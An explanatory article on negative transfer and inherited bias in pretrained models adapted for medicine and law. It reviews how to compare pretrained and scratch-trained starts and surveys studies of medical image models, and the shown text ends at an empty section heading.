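# Negative transfer and inherited bias when pretrained models are adapted for medicine and law

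## Pretrained models, adaptation and the two kinds of harm

Negative transfer and inherited bias are two ways a pretrained model can harm a system built on it. A pretrained model, or base model, is a neural network that its developers have trained on a large general dataset, usually text or images from the web. Other people then adapt it to a particular job, such as finding tumours on scans or sorting contract clauses. Negative transfer means the adapted system makes more errors than it would have made without pretraining. Inherited bias means the system makes a systematic error, or serves some groups of people worse than others, because of something in the base model rather than the medical or legal data used to adapt it.

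A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training normally starts with random weights (random initialisation, or training from scratch) and adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs fit the data. Pretraining is the same process on a task that developers choose mostly because examples are plentiful. Language models learn to predict missing or upcoming words, which requires no labelling because the text already contains the answers. Image models are usually pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 everyday classes.

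### Why medicine and law rely on pretraining

Pretrained models are attractive in medicine and law because labelled cases are scarce. Plested and Gedeon (2022), in *Deep transfer learning for image classification*, contrast ImageNet's 1.3 million images with medical imaging tasks that often have only hundreds. A large network can simply memorise a few hundred scans. Rare diseases produce few cases, and privacy rules restrict access to many of those. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, note that labelling an MRI scan takes medical training, whereas labelling the sentiment of an English sentence takes common sense. They also report that many labelled legal datasets are small, private or limited to easy tasks. Published court opinions cannot fully make up for this shortage, because only a fraction of disputes end in one.

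Pretraining can make a large difference in this setting. In *GloResNet* (2026), a study of brain injury in preterm infants, a 3D network that started from random weights never learned the task and scored 50%, no better than guessing. The same network scored 67% when it started from weights pretrained on 23 medical datasets. The gain is smaller when a network can learn the task from random weights. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) compared random and pretrained weights on images of single cells, with three runs each. Pretraining raised one network from 88.0% to 91.4% and another with a quite different design from 87.8% to 90.5%. A small pretrained network also beat a much larger one trained from scratch.

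### Three forms of adaptation

Adaptation is any step that fits the base model to the task. In full fine-tuning, engineers continue training the model on their own labelled cases, called the adaptation data, and update every weight. This requires access to the weights and enough memory to update them, which many organisations lack for very large models. Less demanding kinds of fine-tuning change only some of the weights. Bommasani and colleagues cite cases in which these matched full fine-tuning while updating a thousandth as many weights.

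With frozen features, engineers leave the pretrained weights unchanged. The network converts each scan or document into a list of numbers, called features, and the engineers train only a small added part, often a single layer, that maps those features to an answer.

In prompting, the user writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, into the model's input, and no training takes place. This is the only form of adaptation available if a vendor sells access to nothing but the model's outputs.

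The choice of adaptation method determines how much of the base model is kept. Prompting and frozen features leave all of it unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but they usually stay close to their pretrained values, particularly when there is little adaptation data, as Plested and Gedeon explain. This is why a few hundred scans can be enough for fine-tuning, and also why features that don't suit the task can persist.

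### Negative transfer

*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) traces the first study of the problem to a workshop paper about meeting invitations. For that paper, *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*, Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005) collected 3,966 decisions on whether to accept a meeting, made by 21 people, eight from a military exercise and 13 from academic life. They took one person as the target, trained a model on between 2 and 32 of that person's decisions, and tested it on 100 others. They then repeated the training with another person's decisions added. The added data helped when the two people were similar, but when they were dissimilar the model did worse than one trained on the target's decisions alone.

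It is less obvious what "worse" should mean here. Worse than what? Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave the definition that later surveys use. Take a learning algorithm A, source data S and target data T, and let R stand for the expected error on the target task. Then:

**negative transfer gap = R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T))**

The first term is the algorithm's error with source and target data together, and the second is its error with the target data alone (∅ marks the missing source). A positive gap means that adding the source data did harm.

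Wang and colleagues define negative transfer by comparing the same algorithm with and without the source data, a choice they reach by ruling out two other comparisons. The first is between the best possible method that has the source data and the best possible method that lacks them. Negative transfer could then never occur, because a method with the source data can always ignore them and so do at least as well. The second is between one particular method and the best possible method that uses only target data. Nobody can measure that ideal, and a poor method would count as a case of negative transfer even if it never used the source data.

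For a pretrained model, the comparison is between two runs of the same training procedure, one starting from the pretrained weights and the other from random weights. This differs slightly from the formula's original use. Wang and colleagues trained the network on source and target examples together, and in most of their experiments both runs started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Their numbers therefore measure the effect of adding source data, not of starting from pretrained weights. Plested and Gedeon apply the formula to pretrained weights, which the algebra allows.

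Some writers use "negative transfer" more loosely. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, apply it to a case where a language model pretrained only on legal documents did better on legal tasks than BERT, which was pretrained on more varied text. This is good evidence that the choice of pretraining data matters, but because both models were pretrained, it doesn't show whether BERT did worse than a model with no pretraining would have.

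The gap also depends on how far the source differs from the target, and in what way. Wang and colleagues varied this by adding visual noise to a share of the source images and random labels to a share of them. With both kinds of damage, the gap rose, and in many settings it turned positive. Noisy images did less harm than wrong labels. When the researchers damaged only the images, using two sets of photographs that were similar to begin with, negative transfer did not appear even with noise in every source image.

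The amount of target data also matters. One experiment used Amazon product photographs as the source and SLR camera photographs of the same 31 kinds of object as the target. Each source image had a 70% chance of visual noise and, separately, a 70% chance of a random label. The method, DANN, trains a network to find features that look alike in both sets. A second version adds a filter that gives less weight to source examples unlike the target. The table's accuracies without source data are calculated from the accuracies and gaps that Wang and colleagues report.

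| Share of target training images with labels | Accuracy without source data | Accuracy with source data | Gap (points) | Gap with the filter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1% | 21.3% | −17.2 | −17.4 |
| 10% | 50.8% | 49.6% | +1.2 | −7.5 |
| 30% | 79.1% | 70.2% | +8.9 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 89.4% | 70.6% | +18.8 | −0.8 |

With no labelled target images, a model trained on even a badly corrupted source does better than a model without source data, which is close to guessing. As labels accumulate, the model without source data improves faster and eventually overtakes the other. So the same source can help a clinic with few labelled scans but hurt one with many.

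Rosenstein and colleagues, by contrast, found that the harm shrank as they added target examples. The two results can be reconciled, because the model in the meeting study could learn from the target data how similar the two people were and loosen the link between them accordingly, while plain DANN cannot discount bad source examples. On this reading, more target data helps only if the method can use it to discount the source. The last column supports this, since with a filter the gap moves towards zero and never becomes positive.

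The gap can't always be computed. Zhang and colleagues note that there may be no way to compute the second term without labelled target data. Prompting raises a similar difficulty. A language model with random weights can't follow a prompt, so beating it would prove nothing. It is more useful to compare a prompted model with another system that can do the task.

A difference in performance also can't always be distinguished from chance. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested models pretrained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, with their features frozen, against copies with random weights. The random copies did as well or better for three of six models at classifying sleep stages, and for three of six at recognising emotion. On a task of detecting the brain's response to an event, the pretrained versions did better for five of six models, by 0.032 to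 0.065 on the study's score. But two random copies of the same model differed from each other by 0.030 on average. Some of these models may well suffer negative transfer, but comparing a single run with a single random copy gives weak evidence either way.

### What bias means

Bias here covers three measurable things. One is a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training data but is irrelevant to the right answer. Wang and Russakovsky study networks that label photographs of faces in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023). If a network has learned to associate bags under the eyes with women, it will report them on women who have none. They measure this as the difference in false positive rates between women and men.

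Bias can also mean worse performance for a group because the training data contain too little about it. Bommasani and colleagues point to systems that misjudge medical conditions from the clinical notes of minority groups, and to speech recognition that performs poorly on African American English, which becomes a legal problem when the software is used to transcribe court proceedings. The usual measure is the subgroup gap, which is the difference in error rate, or another stated score, between the best-served and worst-served groups.

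The remaining sense concerns a single case. A counterfactual test runs the model on the case twice, changing only the name, the pronoun or another sign of identity, to see whether the output changes. In many legal cases, any change would be wrong. In medicine, however, a patient's sex or age can properly alter a diagnosis, so someone has to decide beforehand which changes count as errors. A model can pass this test and still have a large subgroup gap, because it might be bad at the kinds of case that one group tends to bring.

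Any of these can be present in the base model, the adapted model or both, and measurements of the two models show different things. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish intrinsic bias, a property of the base model, from extrinsic harm, which arises in a particular use. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) gives the example of a model that has seen little African American English. It may fail people who write in it, but the same weakness may do no harm if the task is to describe plants.

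Earlier studies, mostly of older language models after fine-tuning, largely found that bias measured in the base model didn't predict bias on the task. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) suspect that this was partly because different measures were used before and after adaptation. Sivakumar and colleagues instead measured, both before and after, how much more often a model picks a given occupation when the sentence contains a male pronoun than when it contains a female one. Across 40 occupations and four models, the pattern of bias before prompting correlated with the pattern after it at 0.94 or higher. The size of the bias could still change, though. In Llama 3 70B, the largest of the four, prompting without examples cut the average bias from 22% to 10%, while the same occupations leaned the same way. Sivakumar and colleagues claim no causal link, so other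 experiments are needed to show whether and how a base model's bias causes the bias on the task.

### When the average improves and a group loses

The choice of starting point affects both harms. Wang and Russakovsky compared pretrained and randomly initialized networks on two facial attributes, using increasing amounts of adaptation data. With less than the full set of about 130,000 images, the pretrained networks were more accurate but the network trained from scratch was fairer, so choosing by accuracy alone would have meant choosing a less fair model.

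An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model twice, with the same method and the same adaptation data, once from random weights and once from pretrained ones. Pretraining cuts the overall error rate from 12% to 10%. For one group, a tenth of the patients, it raises the error rate from 15% to 18%. Per 1,000 patients:

| | Patients | Errors, random start | Errors, pretrained start | Negative transfer gap |
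|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 100 | 15 | 18 | +3.0 points |
| Everyone else | 900 | 105 | 82 | −2.6 points |
| All patients | 1,000 | 120 | 100 | −2.0 points |

Transfer is positive on average but negative for the group. The subgroup gap grows from 3.3 points to 8.9, partly because the group does worse and partly because everyone else does better. The overall figure doesn't show this because the group is small, and the 23 fewer errors among other patients outweigh its three extra errors.

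The two models differ only in their starting weights, so the three extra errors are due either to bias inherited from pretraining or to chance. Chance is a plausible explanation because an error rate of 15% measured on 100 patients has a standard error of about 3.6 points, which is larger than the 3-point difference between the models. To distinguish 15% from 18% reliably, the hospital would need many hundreds of patients from the group, and perhaps thousands.

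## How to test a pretrained start against random initialisation

The negative transfer gap is easy to measure badly, and the commonest mistakes make pretraining look better than it is.

### The matched scratch control

The control is a network with the same architecture, trained from random weights. Both runs need the same training, validation and test cases, and the same preprocessing, because a pretrained model often comes with its own input scaling or filtering, which alone could explain a difference. The pretraining data also shouldn't include the test cases. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ranked 30 models pretrained on recordings of brain activity (EEG) and left out any result where a model's pretraining data overlapped with the test dataset.

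Without a randomly initialised control, a pretrained model's poor score is hard to interpret. *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* (2026) tested models on EEG from nine people who were imagining movements, a task on which guessing scores 25%. A pretrained model called CBraMod scored 48.0% after fine-tuning, while ATCNet, a network designed for this task, scored 65.6% on the same input without any pretraining. CBraMod scored only 34.1% when trained from random weights, so pretraining had improved its score by almost 14 points. It more likely trailed ATCNet because its architecture learns poorly from a few hundred examples than because pretraining had harmed it.

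A pretrained start can therefore help its own architecture and still be the wrong choice, so the test should also include the best conventional network the team can train. The same study also counted how many blocks of weights differed from a fresh random start (178 of 179), to confirm that the pretrained weights had loaded. This check is worth copying because if loading fails without an error message, both runs start from random weights and the gap between them will be close to zero.

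No hospital or law firm can afford to train a large language model from scratch, so those models need other comparisons.

### Separate searches for each start

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the schedule sets the number of steps and when the rate drops. Pretrained weights usually need fewer and smaller steps than random weights. One exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) fine-tunes pretrained layers at a rate about 30 times smaller than the new final layer's, and random weights would barely move at the lower rate.

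The classic demonstration of a control stopped too early comes from He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*. They trained a network to find objects in about 118,000 photographs, with and without ImageNet pretraining, and varied the number of training steps. The scores are average precision, out of 100:

| Training steps | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
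| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

Someone who stopped at 180,000 steps, a normal length for fine-tuning, would report a gain of 3.5 points from pretraining, but that gain disappears with three times as many steps. The gain doesn't disappear for every kind of pretraining. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) used the same long schedule and got 41.4 from a random start, 41.9 from ordinary ImageNet pretraining and 42.8 from pretraining without labels.

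EEG models show a similar difference in speed. In *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a pretrained model reached 90% of its best validation score after 1 to 2.3 passes through the data on three kinds of task, while the same network with random weights needed 5 to 9. A shared schedule can therefore leave the control untrained. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) trained six EEG architectures from scratch on the schedule it used for the pretrained versions. One of them, BrainOmni, scored exactly 0.500 on three of five tasks, the score a network gets on a two-class task by always giving the same answer. A gain over such a control is very little evidence that pretraining helps.

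Training the random start with settings chosen for the pretrained network can also exaggerate the benefit of pretraining. With those settings and only 1,000 training images, He and colleagues got a score of 9.9 from the pretrained start and about 3.5 from the random one. When they searched for settings that suited the random start, its score rose to 5.4, closing almost a third of the gap. The search has to be repeated at each dataset size, because settings chosen for 118,000 images made even the pretrained network overfit (memorise its training cases) when it had 35,000.

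### Seeds and learning curves

A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the cases. The textbook's exercise used eight seeds and 30 training images. Training from scratch gave an average accuracy of 63.6% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, and fine-tuning gave 76.7% with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the only scratch run had scored one standard deviation above the scratch average, the apparent gain would have been roughly halved. Results from frozen features also vary, and in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, two randomly initialised copies of the same model scored 0.857 and 0.741 on one dataset.

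Both the pretrained and the random start need several seeds, even though the pretrained one looks stable. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining made fine-tuning steadier in small image models, but not consistently in language models.

The team should then repeat the whole comparison at several training-set sizes, with the same test set throughout, because a result at one size is poor evidence about another. He and colleagues found that pretraining was far ahead with 3,500 images (16.0 against 9.3) and level with 10,000 (26.0 against 25.9). Chen and colleagues found the opposite trend. They compared ten pretrained EEG models with scratch controls, using between 2% and 100% of the training data, and the average gain from pretraining rose from 0.4% to 8.2%. They suggest that pretrained features need enough labelled data before a model can fit them to the task. Even the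 full EEG datasets may also be too small for a random start to catch up.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect fractures on X-rays, using five seeds for each start at each size. The numbers are invented. As before, a positive gap means harm. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval that reflects variation between seeds.

| Training cases | Pretrained error (SD) | Scratch error (SD) | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
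|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18.0% (0.8) | 27.0% (3.0) | −9.0 | −12.7 to −5.3 |
| 5,000 | 11.5% (0.5) | 13.0% (1.0) | −1.5 | −2.7 to −0.3 |
| 50,000 | 8.1% (0.3) | 7.7% (0.5) | +0.4 | −0.2 to +1.0 |

Pretraining is clearly better at 500 cases. At 50,000 it seems worse, but the interval includes zero, so the curves may not cross. A single pair of runs would give the hospital little evidence either way. If the true gap is +0.4 points in favour of scratch, the difference between one pretrained run and one scratch run has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points (the square root of 0.3² + 0.5²), so roughly a quarter of such pairs would show pretraining ahead.

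With 20 seeds per start and the same averages, the interval would shrink to about +0.1 to +0.7, and the crossing would be real on this test set. But more seeds can't make up for a small test set. On 2,000 test cases, an error rate of 8% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. Testing both models on the same cases cancels some of that uncertainty, but usually not all.

A poor search over training settings could also hide the dataset size at which training from scratch overtakes pretraining. If the hospital stopped the scratch runs early and they averaged 9.0% at 50,000 cases, pretraining would seem to win at every size. If the hospital has only 500 cases and no prospect of more, it doesn't need to find where the two cross.

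### Subgroups and outside sites

The team should next compute the gap for each patient group and each outside hospital, because an average can hide a loss in any one of them. Good results on local data don't rule out such a loss. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* reports fine-tuning one model on a single EEG task at four learning rates. Scores on that task ranged only from 0.861 to 0.890, but the resulting models differed in how well their features worked on sleep and clinical recordings. The experiment used one seed, so it shows only that such differences can occur.

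*From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) reports results for chest X-ray models with different pretraining, both on the collection used for fine-tuning and on data from other sites. Other tests on medical images can follow the same layout. A team that doesn't test on data from other sites may choose an initialisation that performs best only on images from its own scanners.

### Features and objectives that do not suit the task

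One reason a pretrained start can hurt is that pretraining preserves what helps with the pretraining task, and the new task may need something else. A network that sorts photographs into classes should give the same answer wherever the object is, so its training does little to make it record position precisely. According to He and colleagues, this may be why their random start did better, by 0.8 to 1.0 points, when the score counted only closely fitting boxes.

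Fine-tuning can recover some of the information that frozen features lack. How much they lack depends on the model. In the sleep-staging test in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, half the models gained nothing from pretraining, but CBraMod's pretrained features beat random ones by 0.135.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*, studied this kind of mismatch in prostate MRI. They took two models pretrained on prostate scans. ProFound had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of a scan, while ProViCNet had learned to tell regions apart, guided by lesions that biopsies had confirmed. The researchers fine-tuned both on five tasks and measured how much each model's features changed, using the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

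**MMD² = average k(before, before) + average k(after, after) − 2 × average k(before, after)**

Here k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 for very different ones. If fine-tuning does not change the features, the three terms cancel and the result is zero.

| Task | Feature change, ProFound | Feature change, ProViCNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting image distortion | 0.006 | 0.781 |
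| Outlining lesions | 0.543 | 0.005 |
| Scoring suspicion of cancer (PI-RADS) | 0.803 | 0.107 |

The model pretrained on reconstruction changed least when adapted to repair images, and the model pretrained to distinguish regions changed least when adapted to outline lesions. For both models, smaller changes went with larger gains over a specialised network, with correlations stronger than −0.8.

This fits the mismatch explanation, but it isn't strong evidence. Each correlation rests on five tasks, and the specialised network differs from task to task, so a large gain may only mean that network was weak. Every run started from the same learning rate. The paper also says that ProFound's encoder, which produces the features, was frozen, but this is hard to reconcile with how much the features changed. It prints the same two gain figures for both models, probably by mistake.

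The matched control trained from scratch is more informative. On PI-RADS scoring, where ProFound's features changed most, the pretrained start scored 63.4% and the random start 62.0%, a difference of about two of the 148 test patients. Pretrained starts finished ahead in the other comparisons too, so the study shows that a mismatch reduced the benefit of pretraining but did not make it harmful. A team can't use the amount of feature change to choose a model in advance, because measuring it requires fine-tuning first.

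### Ossification

Even when the pretrained features are relevant, the weights may be hard to move. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers then worked out how much extra Python a random start would need to match each pretrained model. They call this quantity the effective data transferred, D_T, and when Python was scarce it followed a simple law:

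**D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38**

D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, N is the number of weights and k is a constant. Dividing both sides by D_F shows that the benefit per character of Python is inversely proportional to D_F^0.82, so using ten times as much Python divides that benefit by about 6.6.

The law applies only up to a tenth of the data that a model needs to come within 1% of its best possible performance. Well beyond that point, with more than 100 million characters of Python, models with about a million weights did better from a random start than from pretraining. Small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and compare the pretrained weights to a bad starting point from which the model has trouble recovering.

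Their settings, however, came from earlier work on training from scratch. They tried only a few other learning rates for fine-tuning, and they accept that better tuning might remove the effect and that large models might behave differently. This is the reverse of the borrowed-settings problem, because here the settings favour the random start. In this experiment, too, more target data turned the benefit of pretraining into a loss, but the result doesn't establish that the pretrained weights caused it.

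### Very long pretraining

More pretraining can make a model a worse starting point for fine-tuning, though developers usually assume the opposite. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. A 7-billion-weight model showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens.

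Developers lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, so comparing public checkpoints does not isolate the effect of more tokens. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, and lowered the rate to zero in every run. The same amount of random noise in the weights still did more damage to models pretrained for longer. In the 30-million-weight models, even after learning-rate tuning, very long pretraining worsened results on the fine-tuning task for two of six datasets and predictions of general web text for four.

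Every model in the comparison was pretrained, so none of this is negative transfer as defined earlier. It does mean that the newest checkpoint isn't necessarily the best base model to adapt.

Work from 2026 confirms the fragility and disputes its cause. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a study that shares some authors with the original, describe the loss of old abilities with an approximation:

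**forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature**

Curvature, or sharpness, is how steeply the pretraining error rises as the weights move away from their pretrained values. Watts and colleagues found that models became more sensitive as they were pretrained on more tokens. A training method designed to find flatter regions reduced forgetting by up to 80% in small models and by 31% in a billion-weight model fine-tuned on mathematics.

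Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute more of the harm to the falling learning rate. In two models whose developers held the rate steady and lowered it only at the end, sharpness stayed flat until the rate fell, then jumped. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting jumped at the same point. The researchers note that this evidence is correlational, but an experiment supports it. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights without lowering the rate. These scored 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best conventional versions before fine-tuning, but 0.3 and 1.1 points above them afterwards.

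The falling learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation, because all of Springer's small models ended at a rate of zero, yet those trained longer were more fragile. But longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of training length from that of the falling rate.

A hospital or law firm can't change how a developer pretrained a model, but it can change how it fine-tunes and can include an earlier checkpoint in the test if the developer has published one. Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest learning rate that doesn't reduce performance on the task. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that shifting gradually from the pretraining objective to the new one reduced the damage in OLMo-1B. This method requires suitable pretraining text. Small updates may not suit an ossified model, which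 has trouble changing enough to learn the task, so the learning-rate search should cover high values as well as low.

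## When pretraining helps or harms medical image models

By 2019, most developers of medical image models started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, but few researchers had measured how much this helped. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Zhang et al., 2019) measured it on two large datasets. One had about 250,000 training photographs of the retina, for detecting diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes) that needs a specialist's attention. The other had 223,000 chest X-rays labeled for five conditions. The researchers trained standard ImageNet architectures and several much smaller networks, each three times from random weights and three times from ImageNet weights.

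They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. On the retinal photographs, ImageNet weights raised the score of ResNet-50, a widely used network with about 24 million weights, from 96.4% to 96.7%. Four smaller networks gained at most 0.1 points. On the X-rays, pretraining made all five networks better at detecting oedema (excess fluid in the lungs), by 0.6 to 4.9 points. But it made four of the five worse at detecting consolidation (lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other material), by 1.0 to 2.0 points. The consolidation result looks like negative transfer, though three runs are too few to be sure.

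Pretraining mattered more when Raghu and colleagues trained on fewer retinal photographs. They also tried a third way of initializing ResNet-50, drawing each layer's weights at random with the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights. This keeps the scale of the pretrained weights but removes all the features learned in pretraining.

| Training images | Random start | Random start with pretrained scale | ImageNet weights |
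|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | not reported | 94.6% |
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

With 10,000 images, random initial weights at the right scale recovered 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pretraining added, so most of that gain did not come from what the network had learned about photographs. Network size also mattered. When trained from random weights on 5,000 images, two of the smaller networks reached 93.6%, while ResNet-50 reached 92.2%. Pretraining added at most 0.3 points to these two networks' scores. Some of ResNet-50's gain from pretraining probably made up for the network being too large.

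Raghu and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for each model, and for the X-rays they took the learning-rate schedule from ImageNet training, which starts from random weights. Their results may therefore understate how much pretraining can help.

### Data size, distance and architecture

In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) repeated the three-way comparison on five datasets and four architectures, with five runs each and separate learning-rate searches. They also estimated each dataset's distance from ImageNet by comparing image features. The table shows their results for two of the architectures. The performance metric varies between datasets, so scores are comparable only within a row.

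| Dataset | Images | Distance from ImageNet | ResNet-50, random → ImageNet | DeiT-S, random → ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 3,662 | 160 | 0.845 → 0.888 | 0.684 → 0.894 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 155 | 0.919 → 0.957 | 0.907 → 0.949 |
| Skin lesions | 25,331 | 141 | 0.664 → 0.795 | 0.576 → 0.824 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 181 | 0.796 → 0.800 | 0.740 → 0.792 |
| Lymph node tissue | 327,680 | 202 | 0.948 → 0.960 | 0.921 → 0.962 |

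ImageNet weights had the higher average in all 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, though some of the differences were tiny. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps more when there is less data, when the images are closer to ImageNet and when the architecture has fewer built-in assumptions. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it doesn't have to learn that a lesion looks much the same wherever it appears. DeiT-S, a transformer, has to learn nearly all of this from data.

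Copying only the scale of the ImageNet weights did little for DeiT-S. On the skin images, the model scored 0.607 this way, compared with 0.576 from an ordinary random start and 0.824 from the full ImageNet weights. *Transfusion* studied convolutional networks and large datasets unlike ImageNet, and its finding therefore seems to hold mainly in that setting.

The study can't separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of distance from ImageNet very well, because the two largest of its five datasets are also the two furthest from ImageNet. A hospital with 200,000 skin photographs couldn't tell from this study which effect would be stronger.

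### The 2026 benchmark of 23 models

CT and MRI scans are three-dimensional, and developers of 3D models usually pretrain on unlabelled scans instead of photographs. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on the same 14 tasks. Twenty-one were pretrained, 17 of them with data from OpenMind, a collection of about 114,000 head-and-neck images. The other two were controls trained from scratch, one for each of the benchmark's main architectures, ResEncL (a convolutional network) and Primus-M (a transformer).

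Nine tasks were segmentation, in which the model outlines a structure such as a tumour or an artery. In the other five, the model gave one answer for the whole image. It made a diagnosis in two of them, and in the other three it predicted the patient's brain age, the time since a stroke or the length of survival.

Tang and colleagues scored segmentation with the Dice score, which measures how much the model's outline A overlaps with the expert's outline B:

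**Dice = 2 × (volume in both A and B) / (volume of A + volume of B)**

If the model and the radiologist each mark 100 voxels (3D pixels) as tumour and agree on 80 of them, the score is 160/200, or 80 points out of 100.

The ResEncL trained from scratch came second of 23 for brain age and third for time since stroke. On both tasks it beat all seven ResEncL networks pretrained on the full OpenMind collection. This is negative transfer as defined earlier. The seven were pretrained on the same images by different methods, so one bad checkpoint can't explain the result. The Primus-M trained from scratch came second for survival, ahead of every Primus-M pretrained on the full collection. But the ResEncL trained from scratch ranked near the bottom at outlining kidneys and their tumours, and at outlining the arteries inside the skull.

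Pretraining on OpenMind helped with kidneys and hurt with brain age, even though OpenMind consists of head and neck images, so distance from the pretraining data can't explain this pattern. The kind of answer the model has to give may matter more than the organ. Some form of pretraining could still help with brain age, since DINO3D, another model pretrained on OpenMind images, ranked first for both brain age and time since stroke.

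These ranks don't show how large the differences were. Each rank is based on an average over three splits of the data, without repeated training runs, so a difference of a few places may be due to chance. On two tasks, all seven pretrained networks ranked below the one trained from scratch. That result is less likely to be due to chance, although both tasks used the same seven pretrained networks.

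No model was a reliable choice for every task. Seven different models ranked first across the nine segmentation tasks, and one ResEncL model ranked first at outlining multiple sclerosis lesions but 21st at outlining the arteries, although both tasks use images of the head. ResEncL networks did better than Primus-M networks pretrained by the same method in 57 of 70 comparisons. More pretraining data did not always improve results. On five tasks, including survival and time since stroke, two models pretrained on selected parts of OpenMind did better than the corresponding model pretrained on the full collection, but they did worse on four.

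### Predicting the winner from frozen features

Fine-tuning 23 candidate models takes a lot of computation. Transferability estimation is meant to predict how they will rank after fine-tuning, based on their frozen features and a small set of labelled cases. Tang and colleagues tested several existing methods and one of their own, InsightRank. It runs scans from up to 100 patients through each frozen network and calculates statistics from the features, such as whether patients with similar features have similar outcomes. It then compares the models in pairs and ranks them by wins minus losses.

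Kendall's tau measured agreement with the true ranking of models. It is 1 if two rankings order every pair of models the same way, 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance, and −1 if one reverses the other. InsightRank averaged 0.431 for segmentation and 0.352 for the whole-image tasks. These scores mean it put about 72% and 68% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. The best older method scored 0.105 on the whole-image tasks.

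A team with a limited budget needs the top of the ranking to be right, and InsightRank's results there were much weaker. Its three-model shortlists included the best model on four of nine segmentation tasks and on none of the five whole-image tasks. Random shortlists of three from 23 models would also miss the best model on all five whole-image tasks about half the time, so InsightRank did no better on them than chance often would. Tang and colleagues had also used all five tasks to develop the method, which should have made success easier.

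For segmentation, the shortlists are still useful. The best model on the shortlist scored on average only 0.24 Dice points below the winner. On seven tasks, extracting the features and training three models took 258 hours of computing jobs, compared with 1,820 hours for training all 23. On the four tasks that Tang and colleagues kept out of development, the shortlist included the winner three times, although two of those tasks have provisional labels. An older method, CC-FV, ranked the full set slightly better on the same four tasks (a correlation of 0.447 against 0.433) but never placed the winner in its top three. A good overall correlation is therefore weak evidence that a shortlist will be good.

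When InsightRank compares a convolutional network with a transformer for segmentation, it counterintuitively ranks the one whose features separate the classes less clearly higher. Tang and colleagues chose this rule during development because it fitted the results, so it may not hold for other collections of models.

A shortlist can't replace a scratch run either, because a random network's frozen features, taken before any training, are poor evidence of what the network will learn. The scratch controls also did best on whole-image tasks, where the shortlists failed.

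### Where pretraining clearly helps

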